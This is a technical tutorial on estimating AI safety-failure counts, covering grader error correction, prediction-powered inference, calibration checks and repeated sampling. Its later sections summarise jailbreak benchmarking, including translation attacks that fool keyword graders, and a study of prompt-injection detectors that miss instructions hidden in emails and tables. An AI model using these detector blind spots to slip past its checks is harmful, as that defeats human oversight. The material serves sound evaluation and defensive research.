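On average, the grader catches 8.4 of the 9.32 failures and adds 5.7 false alarms. Most of the false alarms fall on the safest items because there are so many of these items (120). They produce about 31 times as many flags as failures, so they account for a quarter of the suite's flags but only about 1% of its failures.

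### Working back from flags to failures

Write r for the true failure rate, f for the flag rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity. Flags come from failures that the grader catches and from acceptable responses that it flags by mistake:

f = r × s + (1 − r)(1 − c)

Solving for r gives

r = (f + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

For the invented suite, f is 14.11/200, or 7.05%, and the formula gives (0.0705 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0466, which matches the true rate of 4.66%, or 9.32 failures. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

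The denominator, s + c − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that flags failures and acceptable responses at the same rate. When J is 0, the flags contain no information about the failure rate.

An uncorrected count is right only when the number of false alarms happens to equal the number of missed failures. For this grader, that happens at a failure rate of 0.03/0.13, or 23%. At any lower rate, the uncorrected count is too high.

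The correction also makes the estimate noisier. If the grader's mistakes are independent, the number of flags in one run has a standard deviation of 3.3, and dividing by 0.87 raises this to 3.8. With a perfect grader, the standard deviation would be 2.47.

### When failures are rare

Now suppose the true failure rate is 0.02%, or 0.04 expected failures per run of 200 items. The same grader flags 0.0002 × 0.90 + 0.9998 × 0.03, or 3.02% of responses. That is about 150 flags for every failure, and nearly all the flags are false alarms.

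The formula still returns 0.02% if the evaluator knows the specificity is exactly 0.970. An evaluator who believes it is 0.971 will get 0.13%, nearly seven times the true rate, and one who believes it is 0.969 will get a negative failure rate. To make the standard error from specificity alone as small as the failure rate, people would have to label nearly a million acceptable responses.

A better approach is to have people read the flagged responses. In 20,000 draws at this failure rate, the grader flags about 604 responses, of which 3 or 4 are real failures. Reading all 604 removes the false alarms, so specificity no longer matters. Dividing the confirmed failures by the sensitivity then allows for the ones the grader missed. Errors in this step matter much less. If the sensitivity is 0.80 instead of 0.90, the estimate changes from 4 failures to 4.5. However, measuring sensitivity requires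 a supply of known failures, which a model that almost never fails doesn't provide.

Reading only flagged responses is an extreme case of labeling a larger share of the responses that a classifier scores as likely positives. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) explains that this approach can give a tighter interval from the same number of labels. The evaluator must then weight the labels to correct for the uneven sampling.

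### Measuring the grader's mistakes

In practice, evaluators estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people label some responses that the grader has also judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty in these estimates. They count correct responses where a safety suite counts failures, so their sensitivity is the specificity defined here, and vice versa. In terms of failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

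[f(1 − f)/n + r² s(1 − s)/m_F + (1 − r)² c(1 − c)/m_P]/(s + c − 1)²

where n is the number of responses that only the grader judged, and people have labelled m_F failures and m_P acceptable responses. Grader verdicts are cheap, so n can be very large, but the other two terms shrink only with more human labels.

When r is small, labels on acceptable responses are the most useful, because r² makes the sensitivity term in the formula tiny and nearly all the uncertainty comes from specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten responses of each type first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. For the invented suite with 200 labels, their rule assigns about 24 to failures and 176 to acceptable responses. The standard error in the expected count due to labelling is then about 2.9 failures, compared with 3.8 for an even split.

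In simulations with a grader that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones, ordinary 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. A second test estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the correction reduced the bias for all six, although the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

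If people are labelling responses anyway, an evaluator could ignore the grader and estimate the count from the share of failures in a random sample of human labels. In the invented suite, 200 such labels give a standard error of 3.0 failures, so the grader hardly helps. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven graders was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The corrected estimate compares much worse when failures are rare. At a true rate of 0.02%, its variance is nearly 200 times that of the human-only estimate, if people label a large random sample in both cases.

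All of this treats human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that the human labellers agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. If the labellers make mistakes, the correction reproduces them.

### Labels from another model

Applying a correction measured on one model to another saves expensive human labels, but it is valid only if the grader errs at the same rates on both. Suppose the evaluator measured a specificity of 0.97 on an old model, but the new model writes longer, more hesitant refusals, and the grader's specificity on these is 0.95. If both models have 9.32 expected failures, the grader flags 17.9 of the new model's responses on average. The old correction turns this into an estimate of 13.7 failures, so the new model looks almost 50% worse than the old one even though they are equally safe.

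In general, the error in the new model's corrected failure rate is

[r × (s_new − s_old) − (1 − r) × (c_new − c_old)]/J_old

Any difference in specificity or sensitivity is divided by the grader's J, so the same difference does more damage when the grader is poor.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a case where this reversed a comparison. He asked two language models to grade the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro. The graders saw neither the final answer letter nor an answer key. He set aside a third of the questions to measure the graders' mistakes and estimated Gemma's and Qwen's accuracy on the rest.

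Gemma's true accuracy on the biology questions was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. But one of the graders, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's.

| Biology, graded by Mistral Large | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Both corrected with Qwen's labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
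| Each corrected with its own labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made the raw result worse, and its interval lies entirely on the side of the wrong model. Separate corrections avoid that mistake but are too noisy to be useful here, because J for Gemma was only 0.09 and dividing by such a small number magnifies sampling error.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, all with intervals. A clear difference rules out sharing labels, but sharing may be unsafe even without one. On the mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, and the true difference between the models was only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

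These graders had a hard task, and recognizing a plain refusal is probably easier than checking a biology argument. The warning still applies to safety tests, where models differ in how they refuse and how much they add afterwards. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) computes upper bounds on a safety grader's error rate. These bounds also hold only while the tested model, its decoding settings, its system prompt and the distribution of prompts stay the same.

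### Many grader labels and a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids dividing by J. It corrects the grader's verdicts in the same way that the previous section corrected untested forecasts, using human labels on a random sample of the same model's responses:

estimate = grader's rate on all responses + (human rate − grader's rate on the sample)

Suppose the grader flags 7.05% of 20,000 responses. People label 1,000 of them and find 47 failures, while the grader flags 74 of the same 1,000. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is 7.05% + (4.7% − 7.4%) = 4.35%, or 8.7 failures per run of 200 responses.

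A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the grader:

estimate = human rate + λ × (grader's rate on all responses − grader's rate on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. When there are many grader labels, the value that minimizes the variance is about r(1 − r)J/(f(1 − f)). In the invented suite this is 0.59, which gives an estimate of 4.49%. The grader roughly halves the variance, about as much as doubling the number of human labels would. At a true failure rate of 0.02%, the best λ is about 0.006 and the grader reduces the variance by only 0.5%, but it doesn't make the estimate much worse, whereas dividing by J can.

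In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead of Qwen but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8 points. On mathematics, it estimated the difference at −0.9 points, and the interval contained the true value.

Prediction-powered inference needs new human labels for every model, because it assumes that the gap between the grader's rate and the true rate is the same in the labelled sample as in the full set, and this gap changes with the failure rate. Lee and colleagues simulated a test set with 50% correct answers and varied the share of correct answers in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. The simple prediction-powered estimate was biased whenever the two shares differed, while the formula that uses sensitivity and specificity stayed unbiased. PPI++ is therefore the better choice when the evaluator has a random sample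 of labels from the model under test. When the labels come from elsewhere, the evaluator can divide by J, but only if the grader's error rates are the same for the model under test.

### Adding up the grader's own probabilities

Many graders can produce a probability of failure for each response. Evaluators usually flag the responses above a threshold such as 0.5, which discards information. Suppose a grader gives 150 responses a probability of 0.02, 30 a probability of 0.10 and 20 a probability of 0.30. None reaches the threshold, so the count is 0. But if the probabilities match the real frequencies, the expected number of failures is 3 + 3 + 6 = 12.

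Researchers who estimate class proportions call the first method "classify and count" and the second "probabilistic classify and count". Forman (2008) warned in *Quantifying counts and costs via classification* that imperfect classifiers can badly bias estimates of how common something is, such as monthly counts of influenza cases. In an earlier experiment, Forman trained a classifier on 100 positive and 100 negative examples. It scored nearly 90% on F-measure, a common summary of accuracy, but counted positives poorly when he varied their share of the test set.

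Adding up probabilities has the same weakness. The sum is right if the probabilities average out to the real failure rate, which is called mean calibration, but a grader can satisfy this on one set and not on another. A probability of failure depends on how common failures are, as well as on what the response contains. Bayes' rule separates the two:

odds of failure after grading = odds before grading × strength of the evidence

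If half the responses in a labelled set are failures, the odds of failure before grading are 1 to 1. A calibrated probability of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence from grading multiplies the odds by 9. In the invented suite, the odds before grading are about 0.049, so the same evidence raises them to 0.44, which is a probability of 0.31.

On a set with 50% failures, the grader with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.97 gives a failure probability of 0.968 for flagged responses and 0.093 for all others. On the invented suite, these probabilities add up to 31 failures, which is further from the true number of 9.32 than the raw count of 14 flags. More than half of the 31 come from responses that the grader did not flag.

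Bella, Ferri and colleagues (2010), in *Quantification via Probability Estimators*, proposed a correction for this, the scaled probability average. It uses the grader's average probability on known failures and on known acceptable responses:

r = (average on the suite − average on acceptable responses)/(average on failures − average on acceptable responses)

In the example, this is (0.155 − 0.120)/(0.880 − 0.120), which gives 4.66% when calculated from the unrounded values. The formula is the same as the one for flags, but with average probabilities in place of flag rates. *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (2020) preferred it to the version with thresholds because it was more robust on small data sets.

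*Multi-Label Quantification* (2022) describes another method, which updates the probabilities themselves. The evaluator uses the first total to estimate the failure rate, recalculates every probability with Bayes' rule at that rate, adds them up again and repeats. For the invented suite, the total falls from 31 to 15.4 after one round and settles at 9.32. Both methods assume that only the failure rate has changed, and that failures and acceptable responses each look the same to the grader as before.

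The probabilities that language models produce when asked to grade often need correcting even before the failure rate changes. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven models whether combinations of images and text were unsafe, using 15 wordings of the same instruction. The standard deviation of an input's "unsafe" probability across wordings averaged 0.16 to 0.30. With a typical wording, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 17 to 34 percentage points. Choosing a wording and recalibrating its probabilities on labelled data reduced the average gap between probabilities and observed frequencies to 0.04 on the same benchmark, but the gap was 0.13 on a second one. The share of unsafe inputs was similar in both (38% and 43%), so most of this increase must have another cause, such as different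 kinds of input, and correcting for the failure rate would not have removed it.

### One set of requests and three graders

The choice of grader can matter more than any of these refinements. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, 100 times each. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if a grader judged at least one of the 100 answers successful.

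| Grader | What counts as success | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword program | The answer contains no listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| Trained classifier | Its risk score is above 0.5 | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | The answer is specific and convincing enough | 50% |

The requests, model, number of answers and temperature (0.8) were the same for all three, but the definition of success differed, so the gap between 100% and 50% reflects not only grader error. Some answers contained no refusal phrases but were incoherent. An evaluator has to decide whether such an answer is a failure before asking which grader is accurate, and that decision also affects any later forecast of incidents.

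The method of choosing among the 100 answers probably differed too. In the paper's main benchmark, the keyword program and Qwen graded every available answer, while the classifier graded only the one picked by a separate scoring model. For the repeated requests, the paper mentions that the scoring model selected answers, but it is unclear whether Qwen still graded all 100. One of the researchers also read the answers and informally estimated a success rate of about 42%, without using fixed criteria.

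When the same model answered each request only once, all three graders reported no successes. Their results differed only after 100 attempts, which also allowed more false alarms to accumulate, as in the earlier experiment with 10,000 draws per request. To estimate an expected failure count, the evaluator should therefore correct the flag rate per answer, because the grader's ordinary sensitivity and specificity can't be used to correct the at-least-once percentages.

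A grader's mistakes can also depend on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the answers back into English. Across three models, the keyword program reported success on 96% of requests and Qwen on 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed from one model, the model had only translated the request. Such answers contain no refusal phrase, so the keyword program counts them as successes. Correcting the count with a specificity measured on ordinary English refusals would have left nearly all of these false alarms in it.

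## Calibration: when the total can be trusted

An evaluator can measure failure probabilities by repeated draws, take them from other models or correct them for grader errors. In each case the evaluator then adds them up, and the total is useful only if the probabilities match how often the model fails. Here q_i is the probability the evaluator states for item i, and p_i is the true probability.

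Mean calibration, mentioned in the previous section, requires only that the average q_i over a set of items equals the failure rate. Calibration at each stated probability is stricter, requiring that 2% of all items given 0.02 fail, 40% of all items given 0.40 fail, and so on. *Calibration*, an introduction for medical researchers by Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), places these two in a hierarchy of four levels. The level between them adds to mean calibration the requirement that the probabilities are, on the whole, neither too extreme nor too moderate. The highest level, strong calibration, requires the stated probability to be right for every combination of characteristics that the forecaster uses, which Van Calster and colleagues regard as utopian.

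Discrimination is the ability to tell items apart. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure had a higher stated probability of failure than a randomly chosen pass, with ties counting half. The true probabilities in the invented suite have an AUC of about 0.94. The AUC depends only on how the probabilities rank the items, so it would be the same if every probability were 100 times too low.

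### What the total requires

The error in the expected count is

Σ q_i − Σ p_i = n × (average q_i − average p_i)

This is zero exactly when the two averages are equal. The total is therefore right on average exactly when the probabilities are mean-calibrated on the items being summed, whether or not any single q_i is correct.

Suppose a forecaster knows only that models like this one fail 4.66% of such items, and gives every item a probability of 0.0466.

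| Number of items | True expected failures | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.12 | 5.59 |
| 60 | 1.20 | 2.80 |
| 20 | 8.00 | 0.93 |
| **200** | **9.32** | **9.32** |

The total is exactly right, but the forecast for the 20 hard items is 0.93 failures when 8 are expected. Checking calibration at each stated probability would not have exposed this error, because the forecaster gives every item a 4.66% probability of failure and 4.66% of the items do fail. The forecast lacks discrimination, with an AUC of 0.5.

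Calibration on a pool of items does not guarantee calibration on a subset of it. An evaluator who wants to report cyber misuse separately, or to give some harms more weight, has to check that mean calibration holds within each of those groups.

Calibration on one pool may not carry over to a new one. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested models for COVID-19 patients in several low- and middle-income countries. One model was fairly close overall, with 1.32 times as many events as it predicted, but in a new, similar setting that ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 4.99. For another model, the ratio was over four.

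Good discrimination doesn't guarantee good calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a test of two British heart-risk models on 2 million patients. The models had similar AUCs, 0.771 and 0.776, but the one with the higher AUC overestimated risk. At a treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model.

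### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The sum of many estimates of p_i can have a much smaller relative error than the individual estimates. If each of 200 estimates has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the errors partly cancel, and the total has a standard error of √200 × 0.01, or 0.14 failures. If all 200 estimates are too high by 0.01, the errors don't cancel, and the total is too high by 2 failures.

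With an independent error of typical size s on each item and a shared error of typical size b, the standard error of the total is

√(n s² + n² b²)

As a suite grows, the shared error soon outweighs the independent errors. In a suite of 2,000 items, independent errors of 0.01 per item put the total off by about 0.45 failures, while a shared error of 0.01 puts it off by 20. Errors can also be shared within families of items. If the 200 items form 40 families of five, and each family has its own error of 0.01, the total is off by about 0.32.

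Sampling noise from repeated draws is the main independent error, and more draws reduce it. They don't reduce shared errors, which come from things that affect every estimate, such as a wrong figure for the grader's specificity, a prior that pulls all items the same way, or an update to the model after the draws were taken. With 100 draws per item, sampling noise in the invented suite's total is only 0.25 failures, so an evaluator who is unsure of the grader's specificity by even one percentage point should pay for human labels before taking another 100 draws.

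### Observed and expected failures

The simplest check divides the number of failures observed by the number expected:

O/E = number of failures / Σ q_i

A ratio above 1 means the probabilities were too low on average. If a run of the invented suite has 15 failures, the ratio is 15/9.32, or 1.61.

Medical researchers routinely use this ratio to test risk models on new patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, but ADNEX's probabilities added up to about 353. The ratio was 1.23, with a 95% interval of 1.17 to 1.29. ADNEX separated malignant from benign tumours well, with an AUC of 0.91, but anyone using its total to plan cancer operations would have booked almost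 a fifth too few.

The check needs outcomes that were not used to estimate the probabilities. If an evaluator estimates each p_i as the share of failures in 100 draws and then compares the total with those same draws, the ratio is 1 by construction.

The number of failures determines how precise the ratio is. In *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) give the number of cases needed as

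N = (1 − φ)/(φ × SE²)

where φ is the event rate and SE is the desired standard error of ln(O/E). Since Nφ is the expected number of failures, the formula asks for about 1/SE² failures when failures are rare. At the invented suite's failure rate, it gives:

| 95% interval for O/E | Failures needed | Runs of the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Within a factor of 1.5 | 22 | 3 |
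| Within a factor of 1.2 | 110 | 12 |
| Within a factor of 1.1 | 403 | 44 |

The formula assumes the cases are a random sample from a population. A fixed suite that is run repeatedly needs about 30% fewer cases, because its mix of items does not vary.

### Whether 15 is too many

A ratio of 1.61 could be bad luck. The z-statistic compares the gap with the standard deviation that the stated probabilities imply:

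z = (O − Σ q_i)/√(Σ q_i(1 − q_i))

For 15 failures, z is (15 − 9.32)/2.47, or 2.3. Values beyond ±1.96 occur about 5% of the time when the probabilities are right, so a z of 2.3 is moderate evidence that the probabilities are too low. *Quality of pediatric trauma care* explains that trauma researchers use the same statistic, which Flora first described in 1978, to compare the number of patients who survived with the sum of their predicted survival probabilities.

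The standard deviation of 2.47 assumes that failures on different items are independent. In the earlier example, where half the versions of an attack succeed on each of the 20 hard items with probability 0.8 and the rest never succeed, the standard deviation was 8.2. Fifteen failures would then give a z of (15 − 9.32)/8.2, or 0.7. The formula also treats the expected count as exact. If a shared error could make it 2 too high or too low, the denominator becomes √(6.10 + 4), or 3.2, and z falls to 1.8.

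Trauma researchers require at least five expected survivors and five expected deaths, and test suites often break this rule. The 120 safest items have a combined expected failure count of 0.12. A single failure among them gives an alarming z of 2.5, even though at least one fails in 11% of runs if the items fail independently. With so few expected failures, the evaluator should use the Poisson-binomial distribution to compute the probability of at least as many failures as observed.

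A z near zero after one run is only weak evidence that the expected count is right. If every q_i were too low by 0.01, the true expected count would be 11.32, but only about 13% of single runs would produce a z beyond ±1.96. A test on twelve pooled runs would detect the error about three times in four.

The flat forecast of 0.0466 passes all these checks on the whole suite. It fails on the 20 hard items alone, where the expected count is 0.93 failures and the chance of 8 or more is about 2 in a million.

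### Scoring the individual probabilities

A scoring rule compares each stated probability with what happened, where x_i is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Two are standard:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (q_i − x_i)²

Log loss = −(1/n) Σ [x_i ln q_i + (1 − x_i) ln(1 − q_i)]

Lower is better for both. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues call them strictly proper, meaning that on average only the true probabilities achieve the best score, so a forecaster cannot gain by stating anything else. The average Brier score has two parts:

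(1/n) Σ p_i(1 − p_i) + (1/n) Σ (q_i − p_i)²

The left-hand part is chance variation in the outcomes, which no forecaster can remove. The other is the average squared error of the probabilities.

| Forecast for the invented suite | Total | AUC | Average Brier score | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 9.32 | 0.94 | 0.0305 | 0.101 |
| True probabilities, halved | 4.66 | 0.94 | 0.0345 | 0.113 |
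| 0.0466 for every item | 9.32 | 0.50 | 0.0444 | 0.188 |
| 0 for every item | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0466 | Infinite |

The halved probabilities beat the flat forecast on both scores, although their total is half of what it should be. They still distinguish the items the model is more likely to fail from those it is less likely to fail, and this improves the scores more than the low overall level worsens them. Scoring rules are therefore good for choosing between two sets of estimates for the same items, but they cannot replace the O/E ratio when the purpose is to estimate a total.

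A good Brier score doesn't guarantee a roughly correct total. The average stated probability can differ from the failure rate by as much as the square root of the Brier score, so a score of 0.03 allows an average error of 0.17 per item, or about 35 failures in 200. This also limits the usefulness of certificates like those of Lamb and colleagues, which cover a safety grader's Brier score as well as its error rate.

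Log loss becomes infinite if the model fails a single item that was given a failure probability of zero, whereas the Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of zero from the true probabilities when failures are rare. On the 180 safer items, forecasting the true probabilities gives an average Brier score of 0.0072, and forecasting zero for every item gives 0.0073.

### Binned calibration error

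Machine-learning papers often report the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the items into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between the average probability and the failure rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of items:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |average q in bin b − failure rate in bin b|

When failures are rare, a forecaster can get a near-perfect ECE by giving every item a probability of 0. All the items then fall in a single bin, and the gap in that bin is the failure rate. On a suite where 0.02% of responses are failures, this forecaster's ECE is 0.0002 and its expected count is 0. The O/E ratio would reveal the problem at the first failure, because it divides by the expected count.

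Small bins are also noisy. If the evaluator sorts the 200 items into ten bins of 20, six of the bins contain only the safest items, with 0.02 expected failures in each. These bins will nearly always have no failures, whether the true probability per item is 0.001 or 0.0001. The noise can be large even when events are common. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model, with 100 patients and about 43 events in each. Among patients with stated risks below 0.05, the estimated event rate ranged from about 0 to 0.3.

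A common rule of thumb is to have at least 200 events and 200 non-events before drawing a calibration curve, but Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) found in *External validation of clinical prediction models* that even this can leave calibration estimates imprecise. The invented suite would produce 200 failures in about 21 runs, but about 172 of them would come from the 20 hard items and fewer than 3 from the 120 safest. The curve would therefore still be based on very few failures in the range where most of the items are.

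### Shifting all the log-odds

When the total is wrong, the evaluator can correct it by multiplying every item's odds of failure, q_i/(1 − q_i), by the same number m. This adds ln m to all the log-odds. The new probability is

m q_i/(1 − q_i + m q_i)

and the evaluator searches for the m that makes these add up to the observed count. Unlike multiplying the probabilities themselves, this never produces a value above 1.

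For the run with 15 failures, m is 2.28.

| Number of items | q_i before | q_i after | Expected failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.001 | 0.0023 | 0.27 |
| 60 | 0.02 | 0.044 | 2.67 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 12.06 |
| **200** | | | **15.00** |

One run is far too little data to estimate the shift in log-odds reliably. The standard error of the shift is 1/√(Σ q_i(1 − q_i)), using the new probabilities, which is 0.36 here. A 95% interval for m runs from 1.1 to 4.6, which puts the corrected total between 10 and 21. Ten runs with 150 failures between them would narrow the range for the total to between 13 and 17. An evaluator with only one run should apply at most part of the shift, unless there is another reason to think the old probabilities are out of date.

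Election analysts call this method the logit shift. They estimate the probability that each voter chose a party and then learn the party's total in each precinct, but the secret ballot hides individual votes. *Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates* (Rosenman and Olivella, 2021) proves that the shifted values closely approximate the probability that each voter chose the party, given the total. The proof assumes that the original probabilities were correct and that the total differed from the expected one by chance. An evaluator who knows only how many items failed in a run of a safety suite could therefore use the method to estimate which ones probably failed. The result doesn't justify expecting 15 failures in the next run, which would require assuming that something has raised the odds of failure on every item by a similar factor.

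The assumption is easy to test when the evaluator knows which items failed. Suppose 8 of the 15 failures were on the 20 hard items, as expected, and the other 7 were on the 60 middle ones, where 1.2 were expected. The shift would still give the correct total of 15, but it would worsen the forecast for the hard items by raising it from 8 to 12, and it would still forecast fewer than 3 failures on the middle ones. In this case the evaluator should keep the estimates for the hard items and re-estimate the middle group.

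A shift also keeps the items in the same order, so it cannot improve discrimination. It is the right correction when only the base rate of failures has changed. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) points out that discrimination stays the same in that case. A clear change in AUC on the new data therefore means something else has changed too. If the probabilities are too extreme, as raw failure rates from a handful of draws usually are, the evaluator can also fit a slope, multiplying all the log-odds by a number below 1 before shifting them. Fitting both takes more data than fitting the shift alone.

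*Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020) advises researchers who recalibrate a model on new patients to also report its performance before recalibration, since only the earlier performance shows how well the original model transfers. The same applies to a test suite, because shifting the predicted probabilities to fit the observed failures makes the total match them by design, and only another run can then test it.

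### Detectors under new attacks

A June 2026 study of prompt-injection detectors showed how inaccurate stated probabilities can become when the inputs change. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in text that an AI system reads, such as an email, to redirect the system from its task. A detector reads the text first and gives a probability that the text contains an attack. The study does not cover forecasts of how often a model will fail, but anyone who predicts failures from the text of a prompt faces a similar problem.

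In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three published detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. For each, he set a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a set of direct attacks and harmless requests, then used the same threshold on other data. One new set had 150 "hijacking" instructions, such as telling the system to answer only in emoji, each placed at the end of an email or table. Another had 60 scams and pieces of misinformation in the same kinds of document. Both used the same 778 harmless documents for comparison.

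| Detector | Attacks | Missed | Average probability given to attacks | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | Direct | 55% | 0.41 | 0.882 |
| | Hijacking | 69% | 0.15 | 0.424 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | Direct | 53% | 0.23 | 0.942 |
| | Hijacking | 69% | 0.003 | 0.625 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | Direct | 84% | 0.07 | 0.777 |
| | Hijacking | 97% | 0.005 | 0.585 |

The larger Prompt-Guard-2's probabilities for the 150 hijacking attacks add up to about 0.45. The detectors did better on a set of jailbreak prompts, which resemble what they were built to catch, missing between 1% and 14%. But their probabilities for attacks were already far too low on the direct set, so the new attacks made an existing fault worse.

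Biswas's main example is the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on scams and misinformation. Its calibration error was 0.062 on attacks and harmless documents together, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. He proves that m attacks given probabilities near zero can add at most m/N to the pooled error for N inputs, so the pooled error can look small when attacks are rare. Attacks made up 60 of the 838 inputs, so a detector that always answered 0 would have had a pooled error of 0.072, only 0.01 higher than Prompt-Guard-2's. On hijacking, both versions of Prompt-Guard-2 had an error of 0.159, against 0.162 for always answering 0.

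The 0.907 is harder to interpret because it covers only inputs that turned out to be attacks. Even perfect probabilities look too low when only the cases where the event happened are counted. In the invented suite, the items that fail have true failure probabilities averaging 0.35, although their observed failure rate is 1. The study also reports that the detectors were nearly certain that every attack they missed was not an attack, with one minus the stated probability averaging at least 0.99. This mostly follows from the low thresholds, between 0.004 and 0.028, because a missed attack is one that scored below the threshold. The loss of discrimination is stronger evidence because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or the share of attacks.

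How well a detector ranks attacks above harmless documents also determines whether recalibration could help. On hijacking, ProtectAI-v2 usually gave harmless documents higher probabilities than attacks, so raising all its log-odds would mostly add false alarms. Biswas also tried a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a detector. It missed 80% of the hijacking attacks at its fixed threshold, but its AUC was 0.909. Its scores separated most attacks from harmless documents but were too low, and a shift fitted to labelled examples of the new attacks could largely correct that.

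## Expected counts compared with raw pass rates

Repeated draws, grader corrections and calibration checks take work. An evaluator could skip most of it and report the share of responses that passed. The expected failure count is worth the extra work only if it adds information to the raw pass rate, and it often adds none about the average number of failures.

### The identity between the two measures

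Suppose an evaluator takes m draws on each of n items, and c_i of the draws on item i fail. The estimated failure probability for the item is c_i/m, and the estimated expected count is the sum of these:

Σ c_i/m = n × (Σ c_i)/(n m)

The fraction on the right is the raw failure rate, the number of failures divided by the number of graded responses. The expected count is therefore the raw failure rate times the number of items. If ten runs of the invented 200-item suite produce 93 failures among 2,000 responses, the raw failure rate is 4.65% and the expected count is 9.3.

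With the same prompts, settings and grader, sampling one response per prompt gives the right failure rate per response on average, but it underestimates how many prompts can fail at all. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) contrasts benchmarks that take one to three responses per prompt with a method that takes up to 100. It argues that shallow testing underestimates risk, which holds for the number of prompts that can fail but not for the expected failure rate.

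### More draws and less noise

The number of failures in one run of the invented suite has a standard deviation of 2.47. The average over ten runs has a standard deviation of 2.47/√10, or 0.78, so ten draws per item make the estimated count about three times as precise. The raw failure rate over the same 2,000 responses becomes more precise by the same factor. Comparing an expected count from ten draws per item with a pass rate from one would therefore mistake the effect of a larger sample for an advantage of the method.

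How much the extra draws help also depends on the target. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a large population and splits the variance of the average score into two parts. In terms of failures, with m draws per item, it is

[Var(p) + average of p_i(1 − p_i)/m]/n

Var(p) is the variance between items, which arises because the model fails some items more often than others. The average of p_i(1 − p_i) is the variance within items, and only this variance shrinks with more draws. In the invented suite, the variance within items is about 2.2 times the variance between items. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated count, in failures per 200 items.

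| Design | For these 200 items | For the population behind them |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 draw each | 2.47 | 2.98 |
| 200 items, 2 draws each | 1.75 | 2.42 |
| 200 items, 10 draws each | 0.78 | 1.84 |
| 200 items, 100 draws each | 0.25 | 1.69 |
| 2,000 items, 1 draw each | | 0.94 |

Every extra draw reduces the uncertainty for the fixed suite, but going from 10 draws to 100 hardly reduces it for the population, because the variance between items remains. Miller warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as independent. Doing so with 2,000 responses to 200 items would give an uncertainty of 0.94 for the population instead of 1.84.

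Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the variance within items, because it changes the model's behaviour. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes 0 or 1, which triples the variance between items from 1/12 to 1/4. If the items in the invented suite behaved like this, all 200 would pass at temperature zero, and the expected failure count would be 0 instead of 9.32.

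### Comparing two models on the same items

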